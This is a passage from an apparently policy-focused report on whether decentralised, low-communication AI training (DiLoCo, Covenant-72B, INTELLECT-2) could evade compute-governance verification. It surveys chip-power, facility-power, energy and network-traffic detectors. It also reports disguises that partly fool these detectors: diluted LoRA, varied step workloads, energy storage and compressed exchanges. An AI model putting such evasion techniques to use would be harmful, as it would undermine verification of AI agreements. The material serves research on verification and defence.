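Only the training machines exchange gradients. The generating machines send back text. At two bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is 20 kilobytes, while a model of 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes. New versions of the model still have to reach every generating machine, but the machines can keep working with a version that is two to five steps old, so a slow download needn't delay the run.

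In the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found, the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts for the model to learn from did four times as much computing as the machines that trained it, partly because the system discarded any set of attempts it couldn't learn from and had to generate more. A verifier looking for signs of training would find inference at the sites that only generate attempts.

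INTELLECT-2 began with an existing model, QwQ-32B. Distributed reinforcement learning still needs a pre-trained model, though a developer can start from one that someone else has released. Prime Intellect, which specialises in decentralised training, trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Does the model suffer?

The first DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 to 400 million weights. In the main test, eight replicas of a 150-million-weight model exchanged updates every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raising the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

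Adding replicas helped less. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much compute but reduced perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues studied the effect of scale more systematically. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one to eight replicas and H = 30, and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size. They used these formulas to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

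| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo with several replicas has a higher loss than ordinary training, but the gap shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion weights. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. Results from larger models support this for two replicas, but with four the gap stopped shrinking. It was about 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27 at 4 billion and 0.29 at 10 billion, although the fitted formulas imply that the two methods should draw level at around 4 billion. The team didn't tune the two largest models individually, which may explain the discrepancy. The formulas predicted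 the larger models' losses to within a few per cent, but the gaps between methods are a fraction of one per cent, so the formulas aren't precise enough to show which method would do better at a hundred times the size.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training compute. From the same experiments, Epoch AI calculates that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so an operator would need 1.5 times as much to make up for it. If the same penalty applied to every further eightfold increase, which Epoch AI calls a naive extrapolation, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run.

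In Google DeepMind's tests, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas performed almost as well as ordinary training. The longest test trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The team also got comparable results with a 9-billion-weight model and with mixture-of-experts models. Douillard reports similarly close averages, 64.1 and 64.4 per cent, for tests on Gemma 4 models.

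The main contrary evidence comes from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied the whole process of making a chatbot, from pre-training to conversation, using nanochat, a small open-source system that covers every stage. They trained its model of about 550 million weights on eight GPUs, once in the ordinary way and once with DiLoCo.

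Pre-training with DiLoCo was stable, but after training on dialogue, the model did much worse than one trained the ordinary way. It scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The ordinary model scored 33 per cent. Switching to ordinary training after pre-training didn't help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations drift apart during long periods of separate training, and that averaging them does lasting damage.

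That explanation is a hypothesis. The pre-training result suggests that the nanochat run may simply have had poor settings. Its DiLoCo model finished pre-training with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size and with the same number of replicas. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but the settings did differ. The nanochat run used H = 100 instead of 30, and a different combination of inner optimisers.

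Douillard, Rush and colleagues gave an ordinary model and two Decoupled DiLoCo models, each with 5 billion weights, identical later training and found no comparable collapse. Covenant-72B also responded well to later training. Its chat version scored 64.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, ahead of two centrally trained models of similar size, although one of them beat it on school mathematics by 79 to 64. The nanochat result is a reason to test finished chatbots as well as measure pre-training loss, but it is weak evidence that low-communication training fails at larger scales.

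### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of six operations per weight per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass) gives a total of about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Anyone with a server of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join without approval. Participants uploaded compressed updates to online storage, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful contributions. A validator program tested whether each update improved the model, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. This made it harder to collect a reward by copying someone else's work. Each round used up to 20 updates, averaging 16.9, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run.

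The replicas paused for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so they spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that trained a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82.1 per cent.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU before its chat training. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent but did better on several tests of common-sense reasoning. Covenant-72B's result is respectable for a model trained on a network of strangers' servers, though Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far behind the frontier by 2026. The training data also differed, and Covenant-72B's final phase included a large share of instruction data. Nobody trained an identical model in one place for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores how much the method reduced the model's quality.

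The team also had to adjust the run. It lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and later reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled.

### The distance to the frontier

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training compute of several well-known models, based partly on Epoch AI's estimates. The low-communication runs can be compared with these figures and with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

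| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Type of training |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues' largest, 10 billion weights | 1.2 × 10²² | DiLoCo, up to 4 replicas |
| Google DeepMind's 5-billion-weight model | 3 × 10²² | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | DiLoCo over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | SparseLoCo over the internet |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Conventional |
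| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Conventional |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | Conventional |

Covenant-72B used about a fortieth of GPT-4's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Both of those conventionally trained models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have probably used more compute.

Any claim about low-communication training at the frontier is an extrapolation, because direct comparisons of quality with ordinary training only cover models of up to about 10 billion weights. The bandwidth figures for large models come from simulations. Charles and colleagues estimated that training a model of 405 billion weights with H = 100 would need 2 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy half the time, compared with 126.5 gigabits a second for ordinary training. The tests of how systems of a million chips handle failures also simulated those failures, and the real training ran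 on only thousands of chips.

The evidence covers training across a few large data centres better than training across many small sites. A company with eight large data centres could put one replica in each. Researchers have measured the effect of using eight replicas, so the main uncertainty is whether it stays small in much larger models. A network of small sites might need hundreds or thousands of replicas. There is hardly any direct evidence at that scale, and the experiments suggest that the penalty grows with the number of replicas. Rahman's simulator, which extends the published results to such networks, estimates that differences between replicas alone could waste 10 to 85 per cent of the computing.

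### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI considered whether decentralised training could catch up with the frontier. It judged that slow connections were a solvable problem, because developers hadn't yet combined all the available methods of reducing traffic. INTELLECT-1, for example, had used only DiLoCo and modest compression. Epoch AI thought it would be harder to assemble enough chips.

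The largest decentralised runs had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown by 5 times a year. At those rates, the thousandfold gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI put the crossover about five and a half years away. It then looked at two existing networks to see how long such growth could last:

- Folding@home, at its peak, could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the total for GPT-4.
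- The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of around a gigawatt, capable of training a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current pace, but concluded that they probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade. The range is wide because neither comparison is a close match. Kryś and colleagues' warning about Folding@home applies here too, and Bitcoin miners bought their machines because they expected to make money.

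The forecast concerns networks of many independent owners. It does not apply to a large company using low-communication training between its own data centres, since that company already has the chips. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the ordinary internet, but notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have both done significant research on low-communication methods, partly to cope with failures and reuse older hardware.

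An agreement might also set its limit far below the frontier. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Covenant-72B used nearly half of that. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, the largest decentralised runs double in size in less than three months.

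## Power and chip-activity signals

Low-communication training changes how often replicas exchange updates, but each replica still computes gradients and updates its weights at every inner step. A detector that relies on these computations could work unmodified on a distributed run, but one that relies on the exchanges might not. Instruments on individual chips mostly measure the computations, while a power meter on a whole building mostly registers the moments when thousands of chips pause together to exchange data.

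### Signals from individual chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current into a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. The recordings cover 17 language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and copying data.

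In these recordings, the forward and backward passes of a training step keep the chip busy with arithmetic. The weight update probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update, which inference lacks, was the clearest sign of training.

Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 30 features of each recording, mainly measures of how the fluctuations divide between low and high frequencies. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models not among its training examples.

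In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and on servers with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

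Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics makes the verifier's job easier. A backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on them. However, a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't tell from the energy alone whether it trained on one batch or ran inference on three. Activity levels were also ambiguous in their tests, where 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. The classifier therefore also uses patterns over time, such as regular cycles in power.

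Kimpson, who also used one H200, built a detector that needs no examples of training. It statistically models the electrical current during work that the operator has declared (generating text, reading prompts and idling) and flags anything that looks different. In principle, it makes no difference whether the undeclared work is an ordinary training run or one replica of a distributed run. But an alarm only means that the work was undeclared, and the detector also flagged non-AI programs.

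| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Current, 10 million readings a second | Nine on-chip readings, once a second | Current, 200,000 readings a second |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in a server | One H200 |
| Models trained | 4 to 21 billion weights | Up to 70 billion weights | 168 million weights |
| Examples the detector needs | Training, inference and non-AI work | Training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
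| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

### Disguised training

All the researchers also tried to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises. The fourth mixed LoRA, which makes small weight updates, with a large amount of inference, and the classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

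Rahman and Tajdari held a five-round contest with 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier's internals, and their most successful disguise escaped detection 94 per cent of the time. After more retraining, the classifier detected 43 to 87 per cent of training hidden by disguises of this kind that it had not been trained on. It again did worst on LoRA diluted with inference. The 98.2 per cent figure thus applies to a classifier already retrained on the disguises it faces, and a verifier who meets a new disguise may do much worse at first.

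Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector raised an alarm in all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds of the first training step, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this detector, and none used diluted LoRA.

The three methods also require different kinds of trust. An operator who controls a machine could falsify the readings that its chips report, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware before it can be used against a hostile state. A probe on the cables avoids this problem, but inspectors have to install and guard it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers what a verifier could do without trusting either the chip or the machine around it. The verifier sends the chip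 puzzles and measures how long the answers take. Delays can indicate that the chip is busy, but not that it is training.

### Moving a detector to other chips and workloads

A distributed run may use different hardware at each site, and Google DeepMind has already trained one model on two generations of chips. A verifier would need a detector that works at every site, and the evidence on whether one can is mixed.

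Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier developed on one GPU model could fail badly on another. When they trained it on a consumer GPU and tested it on data-centre GPUs, accuracy was often below 50 per cent. When they trained it on one data-centre model and tested it on another, accuracy was over 90 per cent. When they trained it on pooled data from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99 per cent, whichever model they left out.

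Kimpson's results are less encouraging, even though the GPU and the probe stayed the same. In one check, Kimpson built a reference from a few minutes of text generation on one day, and a detector using it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the text generation on other days. The main detector, which used a reference from several days, flagged only 0.6 per cent.

In another check, Kimpson recorded 300 separate traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, trained a classifier on them, and tested whether it could detect hidden training in the main recordings. In the hardest case, where training ran alongside inference on the same chip, the classifier detected only 0.6 per cent of the training. It also classed all the prompt reading as training. A classifier trained on the main recordings, excluding those that used this disguise, detected all the hidden training in the same case.

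These findings are compatible because the two trials varied different things. Rahman and Tajdari drew on one collection of programs for all nine GPU models, so their test mainly changed the hardware. Kimpson kept the hardware the same and changed the programs. Together, the results plausibly mean that good data from several chip models makes new hardware manageable, while unfamiliar workloads remain a serious problem. If so, a verifier would need recordings of each site's own permitted work, preferably from several days.

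Someone trying to hide training could also tamper with those recordings. Kimpson found that if training makes up about 5 per cent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector can miss one kind of hidden training completely without raising extra false alarms. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made, and each additional site would add to their work.

### Would chip-level signals survive distribution?

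There is a good argument that power and chip-activity signals would persist in low-communication training. An operator can cut traffic between replicas by a factor of thousands, but every replica still needs a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update at each inner step.

The single-GPU trials support this argument, although they were not designed for that purpose. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 nor Kimpson's exchanged gradients with another chip, so the signatures in these trials cannot come from network traffic or from waiting for other replicas. In this respect, the trials are closer to a low-communication replica than to a frontier run that synchronises at every step.

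No study has tested the argument on an actual low-communication run, and there are several reasons for caution.

The weight update may be harder to detect in a large run than in the single-GPU trials, where one chip updated the whole model. In a large run, software can divide the update among many chips, so each chip's current drops for a shorter time. If 10,000 chips shared the update of a model with a trillion weights, each would update 100 million weights, compared with 14 billion for a mid-sized model in Gargiulo and Kulp's trial. The dip might then be around 140 times shorter, and their extra rule, which averages the current over 20 milliseconds, could miss it.

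Low-communication training may help the verifier here. Each replica keeps its own optimiser data, so replicas cannot share the work of an update. If the same 10,000 chips form eight replicas, each chip updates 800 million weights instead of 100 million.

Long training steps are another difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and Kimpson left incomplete steps out of the detection rates. In Covenant-72B, an inner step took about 40 seconds, so at least seven in eight five-second recordings would contain no update. The verifier could watch for longer. The repeated forward and backward passes might also be enough for detection, but the published accuracy figures don't cover recordings without a complete update.

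Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on servers with several GPUs, more than on single GPUs. They attribute this partly to communication between the chips, and they expect training on many servers to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. With low-communication training, that reasoning still applies within a replica but not between replicas, which exchange much less data.

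The argument also covers only the chips that train. In distributed reinforcement learning, some chips only generate attempts at problems, and even a perfect detector of training would not flag them. Kimpson's method could flag them if their work differed from the inference the site had declared, but they would look normal if the site had declared similar inference.

Finally, somebody has to fit the chips with probes. If 100,000 GPUs each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run affects many chips at once, but they would first have to learn how often false alarms coincide. They could also probe only a sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of a site's chips, probes on 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one chip in the run, assuming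 the operator could not steer work away from chips with probes.

### The rhythm of a whole facility

A meter on a building's power supply would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. It would record the rise and fall in the chips' combined power use as they alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients.

Researchers have observed this rhythm on real hardware. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular drops in power on all eight servers training a 70-billion-weight model. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found that the fluctuations became more pronounced as they added servers. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which presents equipment for smoothing such swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second.

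The rhythm in power draw depends on many chips acting together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that on a single A100 it amounted to only a few watts out of about 370. They studied whether a verifier could detect hidden training from the power draw of a whole facility. Companies keep such measurements private, so the researchers generated artificial ones using a model of training power from Ko and Zhu's (2025) *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In this model, a training step takes about a second. Calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of the step, and power drops by about 30 per cent while the chips exchange data.

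The simulated facility devotes 90 per cent of its peak AI power to one large job and the rest to small training and fine-tuning jobs. The verifier has to decide whether the large job is the declared inference or a hidden training run. Inference requests come and go continually, so the researchers assumed that inference has no steady rhythm.

### Tracking a rhythm that drifts

The simplest test would look for a strong fluctuation at one fixed frequency. But the pace of a real run changes as chips overheat or network links become congested, because every step waits for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that engineers use in sonar to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

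1. Software divides the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It compares each strength with the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. This gives the frequency's "brightness".
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains the brightness of every frequency it visits and loses one point for each step up or down between neighbouring frequencies.
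5. If the best path's average score per frame exceeds a threshold, the software reports training.

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths through 36 frames without trying them all. A drifting rhythm produces a bright path that moves gradually. Random fluctuations from inference may be bright in one frame, but they seldom form a continuous path.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the five-minute samples without a large training run caused a false alarm. When operators did not try to hide their training runs, the tracker detected all those with little or moderate drift and 96 per cent of those with the most drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided each reading averages over no more than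 half a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per sample would produce about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test for longer periods. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. A sample that looks like inference reduces the score by at most half, and one that looks like training multiplies it by up to 35. The test raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it gave three false alarms.

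### The cost of hiding the rhythm

The team simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, varying the amount of work greatly from step to step, worked well against the tracker. One version of this method hid 55 per cent of the five-minute samples, but the test for longer periods caught every run within six hours. Another version hid 73 per cent, and that test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long the verifier watched.

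Hiding in this way makes training less efficient. In experiments with a small language model of 30 million weights, the first version needed 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, and the second needed 93 per cent more. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model. If it were, an operator would need nearly twice the compute for about a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection for a day.

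Energy storage could be a cheaper way to hide training. Batteries or capacitors can discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips pause, so the meter shows a steady load. Training doesn't slow down, but the equipment costs money and wears out. Operators also have an innocent reason to install storage, because large swings in power can disturb the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be closer to the chips than their method assumes.

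An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone is doing prohibited training. Large batches of routine inference may have a regular cycle, and a chip's own power controls can produce one. An agreement may also permit small training runs, whose rhythms the tracker would also detect.

Another limitation is that the tracker only looks for steps that take between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings with periods as long as tens of seconds, and Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would take 4.8 seconds a step. Kimpson and colleagues treat a slower rhythm as a choice by the operator that would make learning less efficient, but an honest frontier run might already be outside the range. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. The tracker might also pick up faster components of a slow rhythm,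 because an abrupt rise and fall every five seconds contains fluctuations at several higher frequencies. Only tests on real runs can show how well the tracker handles slow rhythms.

### Three ways to distribute a run

Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one facility and excluded runs without synchronous steps. No study has tested the tracker on a multi-site or low-communication run, so what follows is inferred from how training works.

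The outcome depends largely on how many chips pause together. When N chips rise and fall in step, their swings add up to N times the swing of one chip. If they act independently, the swings partly cancel, and the total is typically about √N times the swing of one chip. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* estimates that each H100 can add a swing of 667 watts. At that rate, replicas with unrelated timing would produce very different swings from the same number of chips:

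| Arrangement of 100,000 GPUs | Approximate swing at a site's meter |
|---|---|
| One synchronised group at one site | 67 megawatts |
| One synchronised group split equally between two sites | 33 megawatts at each |
| 100 independent replicas of 1,000 GPUs at one site | 6.7 megawatts |
| 12,500 independent replicas of eight GPUs at one site | 0.6 megawatts |

**Synchronised sites.** If two sites exchange gradients at every step, the chips at each site still pause together. The swings in power draw at each site are half as large as they would be at a single site, but so is the total load, so the rhythm should stand out about as clearly. The distance between the sites need not slow the rhythm much. In Nvidia's run between Chicago and Ashburn, steps were about 4 per cent longer than at a single site.

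The pauses may be less visible because Nvidia and Meta both send much of their data while the chips are still calculating, so the chips are idle for less time. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the tracker still detected every run when the operator raised the power during the pauses. That is encouraging, but the data were artificial and had one dominant job.

Synchronisation could also help a verifier connect the two sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of how grid operators might recognise synchronised AI loads, explains that when one job spans several campuses, the same training cycle appears in the power use of each. A slow chip at one site delays the other site too. If the power cycles at two sites kept speeding up and slowing down together, that would be strong evidence of a single run and would bear directly on claim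 B, that the declared sites are not jointly carrying out a forbidden run. Researchers have not yet tried this as a verification method.

*PowerScale* (2026) describes a system in which chips synchronise within each cluster while the clusters exchange updates without waiting for one another. DiLoCo can use the same layout, with one replica filling each site. The chips within a site still exchange gradients at every inner step, so the site's power meter should show the usual rhythm of training.

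The occasional exchange between sites would hardly interfere with the tracker. Covenant-72B's 70-second pauses between 20-minute rounds would not affect most five-minute samples, and Streaming DiLoCo avoids long pauses. On this reasoning, the tracker should work about as well at each site as on an ordinary run.

However, activity at the sites would no longer follow the same timing. Each replica runs at its own pace, and Kryś and colleagues note that these methods still work when only some replicas average their weights at a given point. The verifier could therefore lose the evidence that connects the sites, which it would need under an agreement that caps the size of training runs.

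If each replica fits in one server, the facility signal could largely disappear. With 12,500 independent servers, the combined swing is less than 1 per cent of what it would be if they were all in step. It may be even smaller, since Vercellino and colleagues' measurements suggest that small groups of chips have less pronounced swings than large ones.

A smaller power swing could still be detected, because the tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame. Fluctuations from many independent inference servers would also partly cancel. If thousands of identical replicas took steps of almost the same length, their power might still be concentrated around one frequency. Detection would depend on how closely their speeds matched and on what else in the building fluctuated at a similar pace. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations can't be used to test this, because they treat the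 hidden job as one synchronised run.

The replicas might not stay independent. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) considers whether near-identical jobs that share a power limit could fall into step, which would strengthen their combined rhythm. An operator could also weaken that rhythm to smooth the load on the grid. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide.

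This layout has serious drawbacks for a large developer. Each replica has to fit in a server, which rules out the largest models. Epoch AI roughly extrapolated that training with 10,000 replicas would take six times as much computing, far more than the extra 93 per cent in Kimpson and colleagues' experiment. The weakness therefore matters most for smaller models, or for agreements with low limits. A verifier could move the instruments to individual servers or chips, where the signs of gradient calculation and weight updates should remain.

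### How much computing could remain hidden

The total energy a chip uses doesn't depend on whether it synchronises at every step or trains alone for 500 steps, so a verifier might try to detect hidden work by comparing a site's energy use with its declared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work an operator could still hide.

The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. An operator could therefore overstate the energy used for the declared work and run other work with the difference.

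The team expressed the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared work. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides:

energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃ + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses at most r₁ and at least r₂ in energy, and a hidden one uses at least r₃. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds b. The factor γ is how much faster hidden operations can run than declared ones.

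Measurements on an Nvidia A100 gave 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules for declared operations in a 16-bit format and 0.51 for hidden operations in an 8-bit format, which run up to twice as fast. The background term comes to about 0.26. If the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip, the limits are:

- energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16
- capacity: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity in the declared format. This is a cautious upper bound, because an operator may not be able to achieve all the favourable conditions at once. In a test, the researchers hid 41 per cent without using more energy than an honest run. The upper bound is 66 per cent for hidden work in a 16-bit format, which they consider much more likely for training a frontier model.

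The upper bound falls to 34 per cent if the verifier can rerun the declared work on similar hardware and measure its energy use. It falls to 5.9 per cent if the hidden work uses at least as much energy as a realistic piece of a language model and the chip starts out warm. But these reductions assume that the verifier knows how fast the operator's chips were running. No method of checking that speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 100 per cent.

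Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the calculation to many chips, because an operator can choose how to spread declared work among them. Even with the best figure, a distributed run would still be possible. If eight equal sites could each hide 5.9 per cent of their capacity, the total would be 47 per cent of one site's capacity, and low-communication training could combine that hidden capacity into a single run.

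## Network traffic signals and bandwidth limits

An operator combining hidden computing on several servers or sites into one training run has to move updates between them over cables that a verifier can monitor. Model replicas exchange gradients during ordinary training but not during inference, so these cables carry far more data during training.

A meter records how much data passes between servers and raises an alarm if there is too much. A cap physically holds the traffic below a limit, so that a forbidden run becomes very slow. A tap copies the traffic so that the verifier can check later what it contained. Meters and caps reveal little about the operator's business because they only measure or limit the volume of traffic. Taps provide better evidence, but both sides need a way to protect the operator's secrets.

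Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea of a bandwidth cap to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed "fixed sets" of chips that are tightly connected to each other but hard to connect to any others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) developed the theory and suggested tentative limits.

### The two-server prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two Nvidia A100 GPUs and ran software that read the network counters every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly used five-minute averages.

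For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. For inference, they generated images, five-second videos, and text from a 70-billion-weight model. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, which an operator might use to avoid detection.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
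| DiLoCo with 500 inner steps | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes a second |

Ordinary training produced more than 100,000 times as much traffic as text generation. This is partly because the researchers split a single copy of the weights across both servers, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic would have been somewhat lower with a full copy of the weights on each server, but still very large.

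Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. If enforced as a hard cap, it would stop the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. For its use as an alarm, they added a second rule that flags more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The second rule is stricter for steady traffic because it allows an average of only 0.56 megabytes a second.

Even in this small test, some permitted work came close to the limit or exceeded it. Image generation reached 70 per cent of the limit with only one request every two seconds, so a busier service would probably need a higher one. Loading a model onto a server before inference exceeded the limit. The researchers suggest exempting occasional bursts or sending approved models through a server that the verifier trusts. Loading also moves data in only one direction, whereas training replicas both send and receive data.

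DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still triggered the alarm because its bursts were at least 150 times the limit. One update of an 8-billion-weight model is 16 to 32 gigabytes, depending on the number format, so this result is based on only a handful of exchanges. It still shows that an operator can cut traffic a hundredfold and be easy to detect if the remaining traffic comes in bursts.

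However, the servers exchanged everything at once, without the staggered exchanges of Streaming DiLoCo or the heavy compression of SparseLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their test a naive attempt at evasion. They don't know whether a dangerous run could work with much less traffic.

The results for inference are also uncertain. Commercial services often spread a model over dozens of GPUs and may pass cached intermediate results between servers, which this test didn't include. It also left out the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing, and non-AI work such as weather simulation. The connections between GPUs in the test's servers were about 20 times slower than in a well-equipped cluster.

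The monitor covered only the main network card and the links inside each server, and a burst between two readings could go unnoticed until the hourly total set off the alarm. Separate hardware might make the readings harder for the operator to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual server trays using network cards with their own processors.

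### How large is the margin?

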